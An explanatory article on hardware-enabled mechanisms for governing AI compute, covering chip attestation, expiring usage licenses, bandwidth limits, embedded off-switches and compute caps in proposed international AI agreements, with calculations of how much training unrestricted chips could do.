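# Hardware-enabled mechanisms as self-enforcing limits on AI compute use

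## AI chips, hardware limits and what makes a limit self-enforcing

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a computer chip, its firmware or its enclosure that restrict or report how people use the chip. The term comes from AI governance, where the chips are the expensive processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed using these mechanisms to enforce export controls, regulate domestic AI developers, and support agreements between states that have little reason to trust each other.

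Some proposals only produce evidence, which a government or an auditor has to read and act on. Others are self-enforcing, meaning that they work without an observer. For example, a chip may stop computing when its permission runs out, or be unable to exchange data quickly with more than a small group of other chips. Self-enforcing limits still depend on physical protection, the supply chain and the company that made the chip.

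"Hardware" has a broad meaning in this field. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, includes network cards and switches as well as processors. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues add that some mechanisms may need only a firmware change to existing chips.

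### Accelerators, FLOP and clusters

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known examples. People measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. An Nvidia H100, the example used in most of this literature, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak.

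The largest training runs need far more computation than one chip can supply in a practical amount of time. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A single H100 at full speed would need over 3,000 years to perform that many operations. A hundred thousand H100s would need about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as a typical scale for frontier developers when they wrote.

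Chips that train a model together must share results throughout training, not just at the end. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in a long series of small steps, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes a different slice of the data. At each step, the chips average their proposed corrections to the weights, called gradients, before continuing. A model too large for one chip's memory must be split across several, which then have to exchange intermediate results within each step. Limiting interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data, therefore also limits training.

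Hardware appeals to regulators because it is hard to copy. Data and algorithms spread easily around the world, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time, and very few companies can design or fabricate the best ones. Regulators would also need to target only a small fraction of chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate by Heim and Pilz that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

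### How a chip proves its identity

Most of the proposed mechanisms rely at some point on the same exchange, in which a server, such as a regulator's, checks whether it is communicating with one particular chip and whether that chip is running the software it should. The regulator cannot see inside the building where the chip is kept, and the chip's owner controls every cable.

The exchange uses public-key signatures. The chip holds two mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key, and uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that chip and matches that message, but cannot feasibly forge one. O'Gara and colleagues would have the chip generate both keys itself, because a factory that generated them elsewhere and copied them onto the chip would also have held the private key. A registry stores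 the public key with the record of who owns the chip.

The chip also has to start up honestly. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, and the manufacturer normally signs it. A small protected part of the chip, the root of trust, holds the chip's private key and a copy of the manufacturer's public key. When the power comes on, the root of trust checks the signature on the firmware and refuses to run anything that fails the check, a procedure known as secure boot. It also computes a fingerprint of the firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code. The exchange with the server then takes three steps:

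1. The server sends a nonce, a random number that it will never use again.
2. The chip combines the nonce with the fingerprint of its firmware and signs the result with its private key.
3. The server looks up the chip's public key in the registry, checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the fingerprint with those of approved firmware.

The signed reply is called an attestation. The nonce prevents an owner from recording a good reply, replacing the firmware and sending the recording from then on. The fingerprint lets the server check what the chip is running, since the signature alone only identifies the chip.

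An attestation can include more than a fingerprint, such as a count of the operations the chip has performed. The program that collects such figures needs protection from everything else on the machine. It can get this by running in a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the processor where other software, including the operating system, can neither read nor change it. Cloud companies use these environments to run customers' programs without seeing their data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of proposed mechanisms, notes that the H100 already contains one.

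Companies already use similar mechanisms. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone, whose on-chip features block unauthorized applications, and Google, which checks remotely that the chips in its data centers have not been compromised.

An attestation, however, proves only that something holding the private key signed the message after the server sent the nonce. If an owner can extract the key from the chip and load it into another computer, that computer will pass every test. If somebody falsifies the operation count before it reaches the component that signs it, the signature will still be valid.

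*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists what anyone relying on such a system must take on trust: that an attacker with the chip in hand cannot cheaply extract the root of trust, that measurements of the chip's power consumption do not reveal its keys, and that the manufacturer does not know the attestation keys. Designers of commercial versions have mainly wanted to protect a machine's user from outsiders, but here the user is the potential attacker. CNAS warns that commercial versions are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

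### What the chip does when nobody acts

A self-enforcing limit takes effect without anyone first detecting a violation and deciding to respond. A governor that holds a truck's engine to a fixed speed is self-enforcing, but a speed camera isn't, because somebody has to look up the license plate and send the fine. Proposals for AI chips can be sorted by what the chips would do if the regulator shut down permanently.

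A **usage license** is a signed, expiring permission for a chip to run, and the chip stops if the license isn't renewed. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a chip that counts down an allowance and requests a new license when the allowance runs out. The key holder, who signs the licenses, can shut down an offender by not signing a new one.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a chip's owner decides what information reaches it and could block a regulator's stop command. They regard a license that lapses as the only reliable form of remote off switch. An owner who cuts the network cable to block a stop command also blocks the next license, so the chip still shuts off when its current license lapses.

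A **bandwidth limit** is built into the chips at the factory. In a fixed set, for example, a chip communicates at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. This limit doesn't depend on a message arriving or a permission lapsing, so if the regulator disappeared, the chips would keep running and the group would stay small. A fixed set is rigid, but O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap that a regulator could raise or lower. That version again requires someone to hold a key, which raises the question of who may authorize a change.

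**Location verification** measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place, which puts an upper bound on how far away the chip can be. This doesn't stop a chip from working, so if nobody reads the result, a smuggled chip computes as well as any other. Location verification can still be worth having as evidence for people who have another means of enforcement, such as refusing to sell the owner more chips.

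The same measurement can be used in more than one of these types of mechanism. Petrie and colleagues describe a location restriction, under which a chip enters a restricted mode unless it can confirm, by contacting a trusted landmark, that it is somewhere it may operate. This uses the same timing test as before and changes only the default, but the restriction works like a usage license, including in the power it gives to whoever runs the landmarks. Similarly, a FLOP count can be reported to an auditor or used to trigger a halt.

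A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, pairs the accelerator with a guarantee processor that monitors the accelerator's work and can block it. A secure enclosure protects both. Depending on the rules its controllers install, a FlexHEG could require licenses, cap cluster size or report its location.

Petrie and colleagues argue for having the chip act on a rule mainly because rules prevent violations directly, whereas verification needs somebody to find the violators and a punishment that deters them. Deterrence works badly on terrorist groups that do not care about punishment and on states strong enough to resist it. Rules also require less information to leave the chip. They concede that rules are harder to build than verification, and that whoever sets them gains great power over how the chips are used at very little cost. A chip can also enforce only what it can observe, which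 excludes malicious intent.

### Where the idea came from

Governments have tried to put policy into hardware before. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which had a back door that let authorized agencies listen to voice calls. Worries about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology kept it from being widely adopted, and O'Gara and colleagues treat it as a warning.

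An early and influential proposal for AI chips was Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit wanted to let governments enforce rules on large training runs at home and let countries check each other's compliance. Developers would save snapshots of a model's weights during training as a transcript of the run, and a verifier would have to check it.

Two reports made enforcement on the chip itself prominent in January 2024. CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would keep the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a valid license. In a RAND working paper on export controls, Kulp and colleagues described the fixed set and offline licensing, which is another name for usage licenses.

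CNAS estimated that, with serious effort, leading firms could close the remaining technical gaps in 18 months to four years. Firms do not seem to have made an effort on that scale. Thirty months after the estimate, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals.

The most ambitious version came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, who conceived the FlexHEG. He imagined devices that would apply an agreed set of rules on their own, without reporting to any authority. No authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. When Dalrymple, Petrie and their co-authors examined the idea in 2025, they concluded that early versions probably could not achieve this. It would require essentially flawless rules, updates and physical protection, and nobody could justify that much trust in a technology that had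 not been widely used. They expected occasional physical inspections to be necessary in practice at first, so the plan also came to include a registry of owners and locations so that inspectors would know where to go.

### Questions to ask of any hardware limit

A limit can therefore still need an observer even when its rule works without one, so anyone designing or evaluating such a limit has to ask more than one question about it.

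The thought experiment in which the regulator vanishes shows what happens to the rule when nobody is checking, but the result holds only if the mechanism is intact.

A chip's owner may have months alone with it and could tamper with it unnoticed. CNAS distinguishes tamper-evident hardware, on which an attack leaves permanent traces, from tamper-proof hardware, which would make inspections less necessary. Traces don't help until an inspector sees them, so a usage license on a tamper-evident chip is self-enforcing only if the owner leaves the hardware alone, and otherwise depends on inspections.

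A manufacturer that keeps copies of private keys, or an engineer who hides a flaw in the design, can defeat the limit before the chip reaches its owner, and every later attestation will look normal. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the countermeasures available from design through fabrication and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Anyone who holds the key that signs usage licenses, including a thief who has copied it, can issue as many licenses as they like without opening a chip.

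A hardware limit may need three things from outside itself: a way to detect tampering, trustworthy manufacturers, and control of the supply chain. Supply-chain control covers both the parts that go into a chip and the chip's movements after sale, and CNAS wanted a system to track who owns each data-center AI chip. Supply-chain control also matters for chips that have no mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues warn that factories are making these chips in growing numbers, and that the longer the mechanisms take to arrive, the more computing power will lie outside any limit they impose.

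## Choosing what to limit and against whom

Before choosing a mechanism, a designer has to decide what the limit should prevent, which quantity to cap, and who is likely to try to get around it. A chip that shuts down when smuggled abroad would not stop a lawful owner from training a forbidden model, and a government may easily get around a limit that stops smugglers.

### Goals

The narrowest goal is to disable only diverted chips, meaning chips sold lawfully that end up with a buyer or in a country that export rules exclude. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits throughout a chip, each of which blocks essential logic unless it has recently received authorization. This would shut down a diverted chip without anyone having to find it.

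Capping training runs is a broader goal because it also restricts lawful chip owners. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early note on the FlexHEG, lists rules that chips could enforce, including a maximum total FLOP for a run, a maximum dataset size, and a requirement to hold an unexpired license for computations of a certain size. Capping cluster size is a cruder way to limit training runs.

Each party to a treaty wants assurance that the others are complying, so a cap alone isn't enough. A pause also requires rules that can be tightened after the chips are sold, and a limit fixed at the factory can't be. If a government allowed chips to leave the factory in groups of 1,000 and later decided that 100 was the safe maximum, the existing groups would stay at 1,000. A key holder can impose a pause by not renewing licenses. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill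 switches, interconnect limits and workload classification (identifying what kind of job the chips are doing) among the controls for data centers.

The goal also determines whether chips without the mechanism matter. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, note that such chips threaten a global rule on AI development but not a rule about what particular actors do with particular chips. They expect most real policies to need some assurance about all actors.

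### Quantities

Most proposals start from total FLOP. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt work toward AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends using total FLOP in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Training compute correlates reasonably well with a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it by monitoring chips.

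A chip would have trouble enforcing this cap alone, however. It can count its own operations, but a training run involves thousands of chips and may continue later on another cluster. Anthony Aguirre proposes accounting rules for such cases in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025). The total for a fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further for some purpose, includes its original training, and the total for a small model trained on a larger model's output includes the larger model's training. A chip that receives a file of weights can't apply these rules without a trustworthy record of how the weights were made.

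FLOP per second is easier to limit than total FLOP, because a regulator can work out a cluster's maximum speed from the installed hardware before anyone uses it. But an owner can get around a speed limit by running the cluster for longer. A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second reaches 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also considers memory speed and interconnect bandwidth, but finds them too complex and variable to trigger a pause. This objection applies to writing bandwidth into the legal threshold. A law can still forbid runs above 10²⁵ FLOP while the chips enforce a bandwidth cap that makes such runs impractical, and the paper includes fixed sets among its own mechanisms.

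Location and time restrictions control where and when a chip may compute. A chip in an approved building with a valid license can join a training run of any size, so neither restriction caps training compute unless the license also specifies how much computation it covers.

### Adversaries

A smuggler wants chips that work when the customer plugs them in. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. Smuggling becomes unprofitable if defeating the mechanism costs more than this per chip, unless the customer is better equipped to defeat it than the smuggler.

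A clandestine project with about $1 billion is a harder case. At the same price, the whole budget would buy 32,000 H100s. The project could also hire engineers to attack the chips, but it would need thousands of working chips, so a method that takes weeks on each one would be of little use. It would gain much more from a stolen signing key or a firmware flaw that worked on every chip.

A state can do all of this and also interfere with production. Aarne and Petrie list the ways it might cheat:

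- compromise the factory that makes the mechanism
- divert chips to a secret data center and tamper with them there
- tamper with them secretly inside a known data center
- manufacture powerful chips without the mechanism
- stockpile legal chips that never had it

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) require verification to work even against states determined to hide violations. By that standard, they expect features built into chips to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, partly because a state may not trust the suppliers. They would combine these features with external monitoring devices, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

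Early FlexHEGs are unlikely to be secure enough to make a chip registry unnecessary. Aarne and Petrie add that even perfect devices would not remove the need for a registry while chips without the mechanism remained a concern. A hardware limit on a state will therefore need people to help enforce it for the foreseeable future.

### What four plans would require

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set numerical thresholds: the plan by Scher and colleagues, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues (which Koopmanschap co-wrote), Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* (2025) from Keep the Future Human, and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, which aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The table combines the paper's comparison with details from the plans.

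| Plan | Total training cap | Speed or cluster limit | Controls on the hardware | Inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model | Metered licenses, lists of permitted connections, remote shutdown | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Kill switches | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | FLOP caps, offline licensing, fixed sets | Yes |
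| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities | Kill switches, bandwidth and speed limits, on-chip verification | Yes, from the start |

Aguirre's plan comes closest to relying on hardware alone. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would issue usage licenses for a set amount of computation. The rule would apply to fast-connected clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s. Oversight could be limited to usage data sent automatically, with no access to models or training data. A cluster would stop if nobody renewed its license. Koopmanschap and Barten mark kill switches but not offline licensing for this plan, although a metered license works in much the same way.

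Aguirre believes that existing chips already have the hardware for a first version, but concedes in the *Appendixes* that robust, long-term solutions need changes to later generations. Scher and colleagues are much less willing to rely on existing chips. They argue that owners could refuse to update the firmware, and could probably circumvent technical checks if inspectors don't know where the chips are. They would therefore move chips into monitored facilities and give inspectors continuing physical access, then develop on-chip mechanisms so that fewer inspections are necessary. Their objection is persuasive for chips already in private hands, since an update has no effect if the owner never installs it, but it is weaker for future chips that won't start without a license.

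Al Ramiah and colleagues would use hardware to block forbidden runs, but they say their plan would fail without both chip tracking and regulation. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the plan includes both permanent inspectors and challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspicious sites.

*A Narrow Path* depends more on institutions. In an emergency, a compute provider or AI developer would shut the model down. One reader took this to be a stopgap until hardware mechanisms are widely used. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralized than his own, with a single international body conducting all frontier development. He would endorse it too, but thinks it would take more political will.

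### How many chips can escape

The caps in these plans differ by a factor of 1,000, which greatly affects how many chips can escape the limit before it fails. The calculation is simple:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose 10,000 H100s escape, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and their owner achieves 40% utilization. Together they perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, reaching a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. The table repeats the calculation for other chip counts and caps.

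| Unrestricted chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A designer who wants to keep a violator from reaching the cap within a year could tolerate losing about 79,000 chips under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 79 under a cap of 10²⁴. The $1 billion project, with 32,000 chips, would reach 10²⁶ in about 90 days. These figures assume that the owner can gather the chips in one place and connect them well. Scattered chips would take longer. Faster chips would proportionally lower both the chip losses a designer could tolerate and the time a project would need.

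Limits that cover almost all chips can still leave too many uncovered. Koopmanschap and Barten take the world total to be 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so 99.9% coverage would miss about 20,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. Scher and colleagues make the same point against plans that monitor only new chips, arguing that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even as their share of the total shrinks.

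The proposed allowance of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would leave the ban much harder to evade than the monitoring rule. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which runs would require approval and monitoring.

For chips with usage licenses, the time in the formula is the time left on the license. If someone steals 10,000 chips with 30 days left on licenses that don't limit the number of operations, the chips can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP before they stop. That would be harmless under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP but a serious breach of a cap of 10²⁴, so a designer has to choose the license period and the cap together.

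A fixed cap also weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 10²⁵ to prevent the same capabilities, and 10,000 escaped chips would reach the lower cap in 32 days, compared with 290 days for the original. They propose restricting research on algorithms as well, but chips cannot enforce that restriction.

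Aarne and Petrie argue that a limit does not have to hold capabilities at a fixed level. Better algorithms also help the largest developers, who they say should stay ahead and can use their models to develop defenses. They therefore think it is enough to govern the frontier as it advances. Their argument works if those defenses arrive in time, but it does little to answer those who believe, as Scher and colleagues do, that AI above a certain level is unacceptable whoever has it.

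Some goals can fail if even a few chips are compromised. Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking a rule on developing models takes many compromised chips, but breaking a rule on fine-tuning takes only a few, and a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model from the protected system.

The following table matches each goal with mechanisms that could serve it.

| Goal | What to limit | Candidate mechanisms | What they still need |
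|---|---|---|---|
| Disable diverted chips | Time or place | Usage licenses, embedded off-switches, location restrictions | Secure signing keys and protection against tampering |
| Cap training runs | Total FLOP | Metered licenses, FLOP counting by a FlexHEG | Records of earlier training and very high coverage |
| Cap cluster size | Bandwidth or permitted connections | Fixed sets, lists of permitted connections | Protection of the links and a size chosen well in advance |
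| Enforce a treaty | The quantity the parties agree on | FlexHEGs, attestation, location verification | Inspectors, a chip registry and manufacturing that all parties trust |
| Allow a pause | Permission to run | Short usage licenses, kill switches | Agreement on who can withhold permission, and control of older chips |

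## Usage licenses that expire

A usage license can serve more of these goals than any other mechanism. By no longer signing licenses, the key holder can shut down a smuggled chip, or every licensed chip in the countries that have agreed to a pause. Companies already sell hardware on similar terms. CNAS compares usage licenses to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions Intel On Demand, which keeps some features of a processor locked until the customer buys them.

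A clandestine AI project would try much harder to bypass a license than an Intel customer would, because it would gain thousands of working chips rather than a few features. Two designs by James Petrie, who co-wrote the FlexHEG papers, show how a license might withstand such attacks. His 2024 design would run on existing chips, and his 2025 design would need new ones.

### The licensing cycle

In the 2025 design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a chip receives each new allowance of work in five steps:

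1. The chip generates a nonce, and its owner sends the nonce to the key holder.
2. The key holder decides whether the owner may continue computing. If so, the key holder signs a license that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The owner loads the license onto the chip, which checks that the signature is genuine and that the license matches its nonce.
4. If the license passes, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
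5. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it works. At zero it halts until another license arrives.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that someone has unplugged and moved does nothing until it gets a new license.

This exchange reverses the roles in an attestation, where the server sends the nonce and the chip signs it with a private key that must be kept secret from the chip's owner. Here the chip sends the nonce and the key holder signs it, so the chip needs only the key holder's public key, and an owner who opens the chip finds no secret to steal. The nonce again prevents reuse of old responses, because a license recorded last month will not match the number the chip generates today.

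Expiring licenses do not need a live internet connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the owner of an air-gapped data center, one with no link to outside networks, could bring in licenses on a physical drive.

### Why the default has to be "off"

A regulator could instead leave all chips running and send a stop command to offenders' chips. Petrie rejects this option because the command might not reach them. The regulator may not know where a smuggled chip is, and the owner can disconnect it from the internet and shield it from radio signals.

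A chip that receives nothing cannot determine whether nobody sent a command or the owner blocked one. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the chip does in that case. Unless it stops, the owner can gain by blocking messages. Petrie calls a chip that stops by default a deadman's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

A late license also stops a lawful owner's chips, so some proposals make expiry less severe. Under the RAND version of offline licensing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a chip with an expired license drops to 1% of its computational performance. Ten thousand expired chips would then do the work of 100 normal ones. At 40% utilization, they would need 290 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 79 years to reach 10²⁶. Letting expired chips run at this speed is therefore harmless under a high cap but not under the lowest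 one.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a FlexHEG could require a license only for certain work, such as a very large training run, or always allow a basic set of safe actions. Both options need hardware that can detect what the chip is computing, while a plain usage license only needs hardware that can count usage.

### A license for existing chips

Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The license is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains one chip's ID, a license number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's circuits. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use in about a week.

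When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, the firmware looks in the chip's memory for a license. It checks the signature and the chip ID, and accepts the license only if its number is higher than that of any license the chip has used. It then records the number, adds the license's cycles to the chip's allowance and lets the chip run. Because this version has no nonce, an owner can load several licenses in advance to prevent interruptions, but the chip must keep a reliable record of the ones it has used.

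Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time, which is simple to regulate. A cycle count doesn't show what the chip is doing, but the firmware can turn a chip on or off without that information. He expected the work to be simpler than it was for Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish between types of workload.

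The chip needs three security features: a check on the firmware's signature, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and permanent memory that the owner cannot easily alter. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has all three, although he can't tell how much of the secure memory is free. He roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version six. Deployment might take a year, compared with two to four years for a hardware version.

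A manufacturer can install the firmware on new chips before shipping them. CNAS proposes starting with planned exports to places where diversion is likely. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to update where they can. Otherwise, governments could make the update a condition of favorable treatment in future export applications, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would give a cloud company that buys chips every year good reason to comply, but they would do little to persuade a smuggler.

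### Thousands of switches in one chip

In the firmware design, every calculation depends on the same few components, so an attacker who defeats one of them may unlock the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the license check across thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks. Each block generates its own nonce, needs its own license and keeps its own allowance. It also performs a small but essential task, such as addition or sending data left or right according to its address. If a block's allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing this task and the chip's results become useless.

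Petrie's design is meant to reverse the advantage that attackers usually have over a computer system's defenders, which is that they need to succeed only once. To use the chip normally, an attacker would have to get past thousands of separate blocks without damaging the logic around them.

The blocks would be small. A published circuit for checking signatures uses about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds the total for a block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. He also uses this percentage as an estimate of their share of the chip's area.

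The nonces are 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licenses per block per day for five years, the key holder would sign about 3.65 × 10¹³ licenses. The chance that a new nonce matched any of them would be about 10⁻²⁵, so an owner who saved every old license would still have practically no chance of reusing one.

The nonces also have to be sent outside the data center. Petrie estimates about 10 kB of outgoing data, but this seems too low for the larger version of his design. A 128-bit nonce takes up 16 bytes, so 10 kB holds the nonces of only about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kB. A data center with 10,000 such chips would send out 1.6 GB at each renewal. Petrie acknowledges that operators of air-gapped data centers may worry about leaks. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so an operator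 could not easily confirm that the nonces contained no hidden information.

Petrie would include several types of block in each chip so that one flaw could not unlock them all. One type needs no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the key holder a copy. Each license must contain the 50 bits that the nonce selects. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper could have seen 5,000 bits, half the secret. The eavesdropper would then typically know 25 of the 50 bits in the next license and have to guess the rest, which would take up to 2²⁵ guesses, or about a year at one guess per second.

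This design exists only on paper, and its figures are estimates based on published circuits, not measurements of a working chip. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate a chip's physical layout and that including them would take leading chip designers substantial work. A mistake could also block legitimate use. Manufacturers cannot correct hardwired logic with an update, and Baker and colleagues warn that flaws in AI chips' security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

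### Ways around the countdown

An owner who can use the same license repeatedly has unlimited use of the chip. In the 2025 design, the nonce prevents this. The firmware design relies on its record of used licenses, and ordinary flash memory is not secure enough to store it. An owner could copy the memory before using a license and restore the copy afterward, and the chip would treat the license as new. Signing the record wouldn't help, because the old copy would have a valid signature too.

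Petrie therefore proposes keeping the record in eFuses, tiny links in the chip that can't be restored once burned. He guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burned one fuse and 100 were free, the chip could accept 100 licenses. To cover five years, each would have to last at least 18 days. In practice they would have to last longer, because the chip loses any unused allowance whenever it powers off. Alternatively, he suggests, the chip could send a new random number each time it needs authorization, as in the 2025 design.

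An owner could also get around the firmware design by reinstalling one of the manufacturer's earlier versions, which have valid signatures but no license check. The countermeasure is a ratchet, a stored minimum version number that can only go up. Once the owner has installed the licensing firmware and advanced the ratchet, the chip won't start with older firmware. The regulator can confirm that the owner has done this by asking for an attestation that includes the ratchet's value.

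A ratchet only blocks firmware versions below its setting. An owner who never advances it past a version with a security flaw can keep exploiting that flaw after the manufacturer releases a fix. If licenses are short, the regulator can refuse to renew one until the chip attests that it is running the corrected version. This works only if the flaw does not let the owner bypass the license check.

A license that expires on a calendar date works only if the chip can track the date, but the owner controls the chip's power and its connection to any outside clock. Petrie's designs avoid this problem by counting work instead of time. Slowing the clock that drives the calculations also slows the calculations, so the owner gains nothing. If the meter uses a separate clock, however, the owner could slow that one and get more work from the same license. Petrie proposes comparing several readings and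 canceling the remaining allowance if they disagree, because without a penalty an owner could keep trying until an attack worked.

Because these licenses count work, a license for 14 days of work can last longer than 14 days after the key holder issues it. Owners of chips with the firmware design could therefore save unused licenses for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licenses only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

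An owner could also try to bypass the check. In the firmware design, a meter at zero has no effect unless the chip regularly compares it with the allowance, and some ways of running the chip might avoid the comparison. Petrie would tie the comparison to operations that happen often and are difficult to disable. In the 2025 design, an attacker might write programs that use only the parts of the chip without security blocks. Petrie proposes auditing the layout and making sure that every path for calculations and data passes through several blocks. The regulator then has to trust the auditors and trust that the factory built the layout they saw.

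Comparing several readings makes tampering with the meter's wires harder but not impossible. None of these countermeasures protects against theft of the key that signs the licenses.

### Deciding whom to refuse

A chip without a license stops automatically, but someone has to decide whether to issue the license. If the key holder approves every request, the licenses do not limit compute use, although the key holder could still stop chips by refusing to issue new ones.

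A smuggled chip can keep working if its original buyer keeps requesting licenses for it. Suppose a company lawfully buys 1,000 chips, sells 200 of them to a forbidden buyer and continues to request licenses for all 1,000. The forbidden buyer passes the 200 chips' requests to the company, and the chips work normally. Checking chip IDs doesn't help, because the IDs are genuine. The random nonces in the main 2025 design don't identify a chip, so the key holder would need some other way to connect each request to a chip. Petrie proposes unannounced inspections, after which the regulator would stop issuing licenses for any missing chips.

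The key holder could also require evidence with each request. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making renewal depend on reports of a chip's activity, its location or its compliance with other limits. Baker and colleagues describe a treaty version in which chips slow down unless a verifier periodically confirms that their workloads comply. A data center that broke the rules or refused to cooperate would soon be useless, so the license can penalize violations found by other forms of verification without anyone seizing a chip. However, the limit is only as accurate as the evidence behind each renewal.

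### How long a license should last

If a key holder refuses to renew a license, the owner can keep using the chip until the current allowance runs out. In the worst case, the refusal comes just after a renewal, when the whole allowance is left.

If a key holder stops renewing 14-day licenses for a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilization, the owner can still perform about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP before they expire. The cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and 14 days is about 1.2 million seconds. The total is nearly five times the lowest training cap among the plans compared earlier and about half of the 10²⁵ FLOP in the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

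The table shows the same calculation for other clusters and license lengths.

| License length | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²² FLOP | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
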